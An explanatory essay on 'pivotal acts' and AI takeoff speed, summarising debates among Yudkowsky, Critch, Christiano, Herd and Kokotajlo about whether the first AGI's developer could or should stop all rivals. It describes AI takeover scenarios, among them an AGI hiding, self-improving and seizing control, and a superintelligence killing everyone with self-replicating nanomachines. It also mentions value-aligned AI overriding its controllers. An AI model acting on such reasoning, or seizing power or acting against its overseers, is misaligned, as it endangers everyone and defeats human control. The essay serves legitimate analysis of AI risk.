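# Will the first AGI perform a pivotal act? How fast and slow takeoff change the answer

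## What a pivotal act is, and what fast and slow takeoff mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about as well as skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers think the first developer, meaning the company or state that controls the first AGI, will have to use it to make sure that nobody else ever builds an unsafe one. They call such a step a pivotal act. Whether the first AGI will perform one depends on what the system could do, how far behind rival developers are, and what its controllers would dare to order.

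If the first AGI performs a pivotal act and succeeds, the future depends almost entirely on the skill and motives of one group. If it does not act, other AGIs follow, and safety then depends on everyone who comes to hold one, including the most reckless. The speed of progress affects both cases, because a system that pulls far ahead of its rivals within a week has options that a system a few months ahead does not.

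### What counts as a pivotal act

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a reference site, as referring to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page marks this as a "guarded" definition, meaning that readers should expect and resist attempts to stretch it. For example, a researcher with an AI safety grant might stretch it to cover a paper on driverless lorries and unemployment, arguing that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Each link is possible, but the paper would be one small input among thousands, and a pivotal act has to change the situation more or less by itself.

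Yudkowsky illustrates pivotal acts with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary inventions, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligent systems. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealing by 1%. For the many cases in between, he gave no rule beyond the word "drastically".

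A pivotal act doesn't have to be an attack on anyone. In one of the original examples, an AI works out how to scan human brains and run them as software, even though its makers have deliberately kept it from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each lives through about 27 years of work in a calendar day. The copies might still fail to make advanced AI safe, but this qualifies as a pivotal act because they would have time to check their work instead of rushing to beat the rest of the world. Arbital also lists a large enough enhancement of human intelligence as a potential pivotal act, but not curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case, even though it is close to what many people imagine a successful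 pivotal act would look like.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event of this size, good or bad, including an AI taking over the universe for its own ends. Researchers repeatedly found that they lacked a precise term for only the good events, so the usage changed. A pivotal act now has to be good, and the bad events are called "existential catastrophes". Destroying the world is plausibly much easier than securing it, so under the old usage, the question of how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could have two very different answers.

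In practice, most people use the term more narrowly than Yudkowsky defines it, to mean stopping all rival AGI projects. The usual example is an AGI that builds microscopic machines to melt the specialised chips on which others would train theirs. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post, criticises people for also applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply to the post makes the fair point that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting solution.

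A commenter on Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the source of the claim that the first AGI "probably won't perform a pivotal act", pointed out that people use the term both for gaining control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from gaining it in the foreseeable future. Stopping rivals might be much easier, and it would leave everyone else more room to decide what happens next. But a system able to keep every rival down would still give its controllers great power, whether or not they had sought it.

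Some people would rather drop the term "pivotal act". One commenter on the post about usage argued that it divides possible actions artificially and encourages people to look for heroic ones, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant, for example, safe by adding many layers of defence. Another replied that AGI is a new event with its own dynamics, and that no smooth process leads to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major action. Andrew Critch's term "pivotal process" describes a middle course, in which many institutions achieve the same outcome as a pivotal act through many steps.

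### Three meanings of slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who argue about whether it will be slow are often arguing about different things.

In the simplest sense, takeoff speed is how long a takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, according to Kokotajlo's note for the research group AI Impacts. Later writers changed these ranges. In the textbook of CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, a slow takeoff takes months or years, which is Bostrom's moderate range. For pivotal acts, the useful contrast is between a fast takeoff of hours to months and a slow one of years, because rivals can do a great deal in years.

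"Slow" can also mean continuous, with each system only a little better than the one before. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a continuous acceleration more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will transform the economy and the military balance before AGI arrives.

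A continuous takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which takeoff is gradual throughout but takes only about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within a year. The forecast is several years old and is included only as an example of a takeoff that is both continuous and fast.

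Progress can also be gradual before a fast takeoff. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of research notes, describes a world where AI improves gradually until it is somewhat short of human-level general intelligence, then very fast once it crosses some threshold. The technologist Eric Drexler, whom the notes quote, thought that a fast takeoff would probably happen when a slow one was already well under way. If so, governments would have years of warning, and the first AGI might still be much better than anything its rivals had. *Soft-hard takeoff* recommends treating the shape of progress before takeoff and the speed of takeoff as separate questions, which seems right to me as a matter of logic, whatever one expects to happen.

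Christiano's test gives the most exact definition. It measures world output instead of AI ability. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%, so in a slow takeoff output would grow far faster than 3% a year for a few years before growth sped up even more.

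Kokotajlo looked for takeoffs in history that were faster than "slow" in this relative sense, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. There was probably a similarly abrupt doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse. A doubling that took a thousand years can therefore count as a fast takeoff, because the test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, not how many years the doubling takes.

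The opposite mismatch is possible too. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly and have no major effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-driven output starts at a millionth of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of total output begins after nearly ten years of smooth growth. By then AI makes up about a third of the economy, and total output has risen by only two-thirds over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although rival developers would have had about a decade to keep up.

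### Advantage, alignment and the number of AGIs

Takeoff speed matters to the first developer mainly because it affects whether that developer gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the era, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy rivals, because the developer may need to be safe from existing and future attacks. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage may still choose not to use it.

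Who decides whether to perform a pivotal act depends on how the developer has aligned the AGI. An intent-aligned AGI tries to do whatever its controllers want, so the decision is theirs. A value-aligned AGI acts on good values of its own, even against its controllers' orders, so it might perform a pivotal act unasked or refuse to perform one.

A world is unipolar if one actor controls the most powerful AI and multipolar if several do. A successful pivotal act in the narrow sense keeps the world unipolar, at least for a time, unless several developers carry it out together. *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, another of Herd's posts, raises the possibility of a highly multipolar world with a hundred intent-aligned AGIs, one for most governments and perhaps some for companies or rich individuals.

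### Herd's argument in outline

Herd asks what happens if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment. The first AGIs will follow instructions, because people who run AGI projects like power and because such systems look easier to build than ones with good values. If takeoff is fairly slow, none of these AGIs will perform a pivotal act, because they will be too weak to do it cleanly and the people in charge may not dare to order it. More and more owners will then have AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, which means doing the research that produces more capable AI and then doing that research better. Eventually one owner will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever does this first will probably win. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. All of them would do better if everyone held back, but nobody can be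 sure that the others will. The result is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Two days after posting, Herd changed one step of this argument. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving systems spread, even at serious risk. He still expected such an act to be difficult under slow takeoff, and either risky or bloody. The well-known line about the first AGI therefore reflects his earlier view, and it combines two separate predictions, that nobody will attempt a pivotal act and that any attempt would fail.

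One commenter saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first to attack wins, the first attack is itself the pivotal act, which therefore cannot be so hard. Herd replied that the same capabilities would serve for an attack and a pivotal act, but that a pivotal act by definition has to be good. He feared that decent people would hesitate while somebody worse went ahead.

### Which system is the first AGI

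Under a slow takeoff, there may be no moment when the first AGI appears, because abilities arrive unevenly, several developers are at similar stages, and people apply different standards for AGI. In September 2026, commentators disagreed over whether OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, disputed that it was in an *Expansión* article titled *AGI has arrived*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported the model's scores on the foundation's reasoning test but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A theory that gives the first AGI a special role requires at least the developer to know which system that is.

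What the first AGI does may matter much less if other leading laboratories build similar systems soon afterwards, as a critic of Herd observed. The first AGI may also not be the first system that could carry out a pivotal act. Another commenter distinguished an early AGI that helps with AI research and plans training runs from one that can directly rewrite itself to become more intelligent. He or she expected at least two or three years of human-level AI before full self-improvement. Herd answered that he meant systems that need no humans in the loop. He said these could not arrive until robots of roughly human ability were commercially available, at the earliest, and in 2024 he expected such robots within ten years. On that timetable, several developers could own an AGI before any of them had the kind his argument is about.

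## The argument that the first AGI must act

Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. The case takes up only a few of the entries, and he didn't set it out as a formal argument, but put in order it runs roughly like this:

1. An unaligned AGI, once it is capable enough, will kill everyone.
2. Other groups will be able to build such a system within months or a few years of the first AGI, and sooner or later one of them will.
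3. Nobody can defend against a superintelligent attacker once it is running.
4. So whoever has a safe AGI first must use it to prevent the others from building theirs.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky describes an attack that he considers the minimum a superintelligence could do. The AGI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, drift around the world on the wind, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. The story also supports the third premise, because the victims would have no time to respond. But it is a thought experiment based on analyses of what nanotechnology could do in principle, and nobody has built anything like these machines.

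The second premise rests on the spread of hardware and knowledge. Chips that can train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so groups with less and less computing power become able to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. A year earlier, in a published conversation with AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he guessed that there would be, at best, three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI and could all choose not to make it dangerously capable. He gave no calculation for either figure. *AGI Ruin* adds that if every large developer held back, they would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

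The conclusion applies only if somebody has a safe AGI, but Yudkowsky's standard for safety was low. He would accept a system that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought even this was far beyond what developers were on course to achieve. He was therefore arguing about what survival would require, not predicting that the first developer would manage it.

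### Why a weak system would not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that building only systems too limited to be dangerous is not enough. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but owning one doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The cautious developer needs a "pivotal weak act", one that an AGI too weak to cause a catastrophe could perform and that would keep every other AGI from being a threat. Yudkowsky claims that there are no such acts.

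Yudkowsky argues that if people could stop all rival projects without powerful AI, they could do it today. They can't, because the people running those projects are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. They would therefore need an AI that can find a method they could not have found themselves. But a system that can out-think capable opponents on that scale can also do a great deal of harm, whatever its makers built it for. Yudkowsky compares this to training a system to drive red cars well, which also gives it the ability to drive blue ones. At best, the makers can build a system that has the dangerous ability but refuses to use it, and their safety then depends on it continuing to refuse.

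Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is "burn all GPUs", which means melting the graphics processing units on which developers train most AI. He says he wouldn't do this, because the open world is so complicated that aligning a system for the job would be needlessly difficult. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but didn't name it because it was just as politically unacceptable. The GPU example slightly overestimates the power a developer would need, and researchers can use it to test alignment plans by asking whether a plan would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky thinks many clever-sounding plans fail this test, either because the resulting system would be too weak or because a system that strong would no longer be easy to align.

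Ngo suggested a gentler candidate, having the AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than building nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems might still be safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky responded that every output of an AI affects the world, and that a powerful unaligned mind could use any output to start something dangerous. But he said that if an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could somehow save the world, building it would be the obvious line of research.

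The dilemma leaves out tasks that are beyond people because they take too many hours of work, not because they take superhuman insight. A million copies of a competent AI programmer, none cleverer than its supervisors, could find and repair weaknesses in the world's software, which no company could pay people to do. This wouldn't stop a rival AGI project, but it shows that a task people can't do now doesn't necessarily require a dangerous mind. Christiano makes a related point about large engineering projects. He expects AI systems to carry them out by learning many small tasks and combining them in big collaborations that at first include many people. Yudkowsky doubts that such training would carry over to something like nanotechnology, where a million failed attempts would cost too much. An AI also couldn't learn to burn all the GPUs through repeated attempts, because other people would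 notice the first one.

Gradual progress does not settle this disagreement. Even if AI improves in small steps, it may become dangerous enough to end the world before it becomes useful enough to secure it. In that case, no safe system would be strong enough. The best answer to Yudkowsky would be a specific act that looks both sufficient and safe. He says that people have looked for one and failed, which is some evidence for his claim, although they were a small community thinking about systems that did not yet exist.

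### Whether somebody else could stop the others

Critch attacked the argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. In his version, the first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. The second is that if the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for example with nanotechnology or with drones carrying small electromagnetic weapons.

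Critch accepts both steps, except that he would write that "the world allows" the other projects to continue, instead of "the group allows" it. His objection follows from this change, because it means the first group is not the only one that could stop the others. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help regulate everybody. Critch does think humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to do it, partly because rivals who learned of the plan would be frightened into racing.

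Critch is right that the conclusion follows from the two steps only if nobody else will stop the other projects in time. But a commenter on his post replied that the advocates of pivotal acts "aren't engaging in a fallacy". According to the commenter, they believe this missing premise because they are much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act on it. They picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Saying that the problem is the United Nations' job doesn't help them if they can't get the United Nations to care. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action is harmful, and thought that most people who expected institutions to listen already opposed unilateral acts.

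The remaining disagreement is about how governments will behave. Another commenter suspected that even supporters of a pivotal act think it is unlikely to succeed, but think regulation is less likely to. The commenter attributed this partly to the libertarian background of some of the field's founders, and wondered whether governments were as slow and incompetent as those founders supposed. A third described a trade-off in which almost everyone needs both technical and political ability, and needs more of one if they have less of the other. The exceptions are someone who could build a godlike AI in a basement, who would need no political ability, and a ruler who already controlled the world, who would need no technical ability.

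Critch responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed that there are no pivotal weak acts but concluded, unlike Yudkowsky, that no single institution should attempt a pivotal act, because anything strong enough to stop all other AGIs is dangerous. He proposed that states and companies share the work in a pivotal process. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. This seems a fair criticism of the proposal as it stood, but it doesn't show that one company should do the enforcing.

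Yudkowsky now asks governments to act. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call for a global shutdown of AI development, as The Decoder's *“If anyone builds it, everyone dies,” researchers warn* reports. The book's online resources, which MIRI staff assembled, include a draft treaty. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers will almost certainly fail to give AIs motives that stay aligned. If they are right, no first developer will have a safe AGI to act with, so the 2022 argument applies to no one. The argument's first two premises are unaffected, and without a safe AGI, a worldwide halt is the only remaining way to keep everyone from building an unsafe one.

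### Whether it has to be one act

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* two weeks after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He began with a long list of agreements, including that powerful AI systems could deliberately and permanently take control from people, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that getting every country not to build them would be very difficult, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone accepted the danger. But he rejected the idea that one system has to remove the danger in one step.

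He listed three things that aligned AI systems could do instead. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy", meaning the easy gains that might otherwise let an unaligned AI grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI might need to make money fast, break into badly protected computers and exploit discoveries that nobody else has made. It would find far fewer opportunities if thousands of well-behaved systems were already trading, repairing software and doing research. Each contribution lowers the risk somewhat, and none has to be decisive.

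Christiano also objected to the power that a pivotal act would require. A laboratory strong enough to control everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. Preferring a pivotal act to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about what governments will and won't do, and Christiano did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that. He admitted that an international policy of this kind would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

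Christiano acknowledged that he stated most of his disagreements without argument. One of his points of agreement makes it harder to rely on demonstrating the risk. He thought there might be no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year, so a convincing demonstration might come when there was little time left to use it.

A proponent of pivotal acts can also answer that well-behaved AIs of equal strength aren't enough if attack is easier than defence, because an attacker needs only one working method and the defenders have to block them all. Someone on Christiano's side can reply that new weapons would arrive one at a time, and that states could build protections against each or restrict access to it, as they do with dangerous technologies now. If AI did most of this work, the defenders might get through several decades' worth in a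 few years. But the attackers' AIs would be working faster too, so this helps only if defence can keep pace.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the exchange in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023). She traced several of the disagreements, including the one over pivotal acts, to different expectations about takeoff. She shared some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thought was full of assumptions and likely to start unproductive political arguments. She preferred to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which leaves open whether the defence is one act or many. She dropped Yudkowsky's picture of how the defence would work but kept his technical requirement that somebody build an aligned AI capable enough to be part of it.

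### Which premises need a fast takeoff

The first premise, that a capable enough unaligned AGI kills everyone, does not depend on how quickly AI reaches that level. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time with weaker systems. Christiano thinks they could learn a lot about alignment from these systems, whereas Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Takeoff speed therefore affects how likely someone is to build an unaligned AGI, but has much less effect on what happens afterwards.

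The second premise is more likely to be true under a slow takeoff, because rivals are then likely to be close behind. Under a fast takeoff, the leader might be able to stop its rivals before they got close.

The third premise depends much more on takeoff speed. In Yudkowsky's story, a superintelligence attacks a world of unassisted humans. Christiano considers this unlikely because, by the time any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed them in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. An attacker would then face defenders with AIs nearly as good as itself. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, accepts that the argument as stated fails in a slow takeoff unless two conditions hold: conflict favours either the attacker or the side with a small advantage in intelligence, and the weapons are cheap or easy to hide.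 He thinks both conditions probably hold.

The conclusion depends on a fast takeoff more than any of the premises do, because it assumes that the first developer can stop the others, which Herd doubted for a slow takeoff. The premise that Critch found missing is also more plausible if takeoff is fast. Governments that have watched AI transform the economy for several years have had more opportunity to see the danger than governments surprised within a month, though they may waste it, as Christiano's own pessimism suggests.

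Much therefore depends on whether AI progress will speed up abruptly when AI becomes able to improve itself. Christiano expects no crucial threshold. He thinks AI systems will do research as people do and gradually get better at it. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, argues instead that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Kosoy uses a mathematical model to illustrate how growth that is smooth at first could suddenly become much faster. In the model, which Christiano had used earlier, AI ability x grows according to dx/dt = x², with the solution x = 1/(T − t), a smooth curve that reaches infinity at time T. Christiano pointed out that a new way of doing things usually starts out worse than the old one, so ability doesn't jump when the new one overtakes it. Kosoy accepts this, but suggests that AI designed specifically for self-improvement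 might follow a second, steeper curve.

Suppose the old curve starts at x = 0.1, so it reaches infinity after ten years, and the new one follows dx/dt = 10x². After five years the old curve has reached 0.2. If the new curve takes over at that moment, ability is still 0.2, but it is growing ten times as fast and will reach infinity in six months instead of five years. Observers would have seen five years of steady progress and no jump. The numbers are invented, and Kosoy's claim that self-improvement has its own, steeper curve rests on her theoretical models of learning. But if she is right, a developer whose system reached the new curve first might soon have the lead that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires, even if takeoff had looked slow until then.

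## How takeoff speed sets the first developer's lead

A critic of Herd's essay thought that the first AGI matters much less if others soon follow, and called Herd's claim about the first AGI by far the weakest part of the essay. Herd replied that a world with many AGIs was the danger he was warning about. But he didn't dispute that the others would arrive soon, and if they do, the first developer may never have a chance to act alone.

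Whether a follower catches up soon enough depends on how much the leader gets done in the meantime. The clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. The progress lead is how much more the leader has achieved, measured in months or years of progress at the ordinary pace. The two are equal while everyone works at that pace, but they differ when AI speeds up research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who looked for fast takeoffs in history, once made an argument that confused them.

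### Whether thirty years was ever enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to dominate the world. He accepted Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. But he did not accept the common inference that no single project could pull far ahead, because innovations would spread by trade and theft and the weaker projects would unite against the strongest.

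His evidence came mostly from the history of war. He applied chess Elo ratings, in which 400 extra points give a player about a 90% chance of winning, to states. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He also said the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one iron-hulled steamship could defeat all the older ships together. He concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. But several great powers were always close in strength, and they kept each other in check.

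If progress runs ten times faster, three years bring as much change as thirty did at the old pace. If it runs a hundred times faster, the same change takes a little under four months. Leads of a few months to a few years are fairly common in technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

A commenter doubted the historical claim, arguing that Germany's 1939 army, sent back to 1910, would have beaten whatever it met only until its tanks ran out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or steel. Kokotajlo thought the Germans could have taken western Europe first and rebuilt their supplies there, but he admitted he might be wrong. The commenter also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989.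 The United States suffered a political defeat there despite its overwhelming technological advantage.

These cases suggest that the necessary lead may be longer than 30 years, or may depend on supplies and aims as much as on technology, but some lead might still be enough. A different commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo had drawn a conclusion about companies from the history of states. An AI company 30 years ahead of the world would still be based in a country without that lead, and would depend on that country for everything it didn't make itself.

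### Whether a developer can keep its discoveries to itself

Kokotajlo described a toy model to show how one project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use everything that anyone has published, plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even if the others combined make far more discoveries. If having more discoveries to use also helps a project make new ones faster, the leader accumulates secrets faster than its rivals and its lead grows.

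In practice secrets leak, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research sped up 10 to 100 times, because leaking and spying depend on people and institutions that would not speed up as much. England's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

Stolen code may also be less useful than it seems. One commenter doubted that a slower team could learn within 0.3 years to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader does. Another expected people to learn faster too, since they could automate much of the testing.

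In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and the best of them starts a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and the leader would need a speed-up of at least 60 times to meet Kokotajlo's 30-year standard.

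Christiano doubted that a company could afford so much secrecy. Companies sell access to their inventions and spend the revenue on making more. A company that refuses to sell has less to spend than its competitors, and in a very fast-growing economy its investors would soon be much poorer than those in companies that sell. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already survived for years without profits. DeepMind, for example, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

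A company can also sell access to a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This brings in money and protects the company's secrets, but any rival developers among the customers can use the system to speed up their own research.

Christiano conceded that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not concede the same for a company. He argued that a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and he would call a project that large a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that the leader needed more computing power than any single rival, not more than all of them combined. He added that a government could tax a booming AI industry and spend the money on a project that kept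 all its discoveries secret. They therefore agreed that a state could more plausibly gain a decisive lead than a company could.

Rivals could also combine against the leader and keep their discoveries from it. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, because a coalition covering much of the world would contain many people who might leak to the leader, while the leader would only have to watch its own staff. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength instead. But this counts against his argument, since a coalition with a nearly equal rival has no decisive advantage.

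### The mistake about clock time

A few months after publishing, Kokotajlo noticed a flaw that, as far as he could tell, none of his commenters had caught. He had measured the lead in secret discoveries when he argued that it would grow, and in years when he argued that it would be large enough. The two are related by a simple formula:

clock-time lead = progress lead ÷ the follower's pace

Suppose a follower is 100 discoveries behind the leader and makes ten a month. It needs ten months to reach the leader's present position. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the follower makes 100 discoveries a month and needs only one month. The leader is still 100 discoveries ahead, but the speedup alone has cut its lead in time from ten months to one.

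Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if every project keeps its discoveries secret and speeds up only through its own work. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly. The wind stands for published research, which speeds up every project at once.

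A leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would therefore find it hard to keep its lead. Kokotajlo judged that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as extending one to thirty years during the twentieth century. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era and that present-day leads of 0.3 to 3 years were plausible, but he called his original argument wrong because he no longer thought a developer could easily keep such a lead while everything accelerated.

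As an exception, he thought a single company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for the 30% figure. It is reasonable to expect a company that produces more of its own progress to gain more ground on competitors that rely on progress made elsewhere, but whether any company would do so much of the research depends on how many others have comparable staff, chips and AI systems.

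A reader asked whether the ability to dominate the world depends on clock time rather than the number of discoveries. Kokotajlo said "maybe" and described his model as a bit janky. The reader's version seems better, because 30 years of industrial-era progress is an amount of progress. If a developer is three years ahead when everyone speeds up tenfold, it is still only three years of progress ahead, far short of thirty. Clock time still matters, because using an advantage takes time and the leader has to finish before its rivals catch up.

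### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two leads behave. A follower is four months behind the leader when the leader reaches AGI, which lets a developer work ten times faster. If the follower has no such help until it builds its own AGI four months later, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress in the meantime. When the follower reaches AGI, it is 40 months of progress behind and needs four months to cover that distance at its new speed.

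Now suppose both developers speed up on the day the leader reaches AGI, perhaps because the leader sells access to its system or somebody steals it. The follower is still four months of progress behind, but at ten times the pace it covers them in about 12 days. With a twofold speed-up, the contrast is much smaller.

| Speed-up | Who speeds up | Progress lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Leader first, follower four months later | 40 months | 4 months |
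| Tenfold | Both at once | 4 months | About 12 days |
| Twofold | Leader first, follower four months later | 8 months | 4 months |
| Twofold | Both at once | 4 months | 2 months |

Herd's critic is right about the cases where both developers speed up at once. With a tenfold speed-up, the first developer would have less than two weeks before its rival reached the same point, and only four months' worth of extra research to use in that time. If only the leader speeds up, the other AGI still arrives "soon", four months later, but by then the leader has done more than three years of work. So we can't judge how much the first AGI matters just from when the second will arrive.

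In a gradual takeoff the follower would fall somewhere between these extremes, because it would already have systems almost as good as AGI. Suppose these let it do research at eight times the ordinary pace, while the leader's AGI allows ten times. The follower then covers its four missing months in about 15 days, during which the leader makes five months of progress. If AGI instead raised the pace from ordinary to ten times in one jump, the follower would need the full four months, and the leader would make 40 months of progress in that time. A fast takeoff helps the leader mainly because the follower's systems speed up its research so little just before it reaches AGI.

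Even 40 months is only about a ninth of Kokotajlo's thirty years. To do thirty years of ordinary research in a four-month head start, a developer would need to work 90 times faster than usual, which is close to the top of the range he took from Christiano. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo had whole economies in mind, including their factories, ships and armies. An AI company could do thirty years of software research without having the weapons that an economy would build in that time.

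The example also assumes that the speed-up lasts, but better algorithms must eventually run into limits. If ordinary research would reach those limits in five to ten years, a developer working a hundred times faster would reach them in roughly 18 to 37 days, and its progress lead would then stop growing. Its advantage would be great but temporary. A follower that sped up four months after the leader would have nothing comparable for most of those months, then catch up completely within a few weeks of speeding up.

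### How close together developers are now

Present-day leads look short. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the median stay at the top of the index is about seven weeks. This measures how long a leader keeps the top spot, rather than how far behind its rivals are. If two companies took turns releasing a new best model, each doing so every fourteen weeks, they would swap places every seven weeks regardless of which had the better system in its laboratory. Still, the quick turnover is some evidence against a large lead, because it shows that no company has been able to keep the others from passing it in public.

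Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. This gap is a closer match to a clock-time lead because it measures how long the rest of the world waits for an ability the leader already has. But the leader's nearest competitor is probably another company with a closed model, which may be much less than four months behind. On the other hand, companies can keep their best systems for internal use, in which case comparing released models would understate the true lead. A company that expected a takeoff would have more reason to do this.

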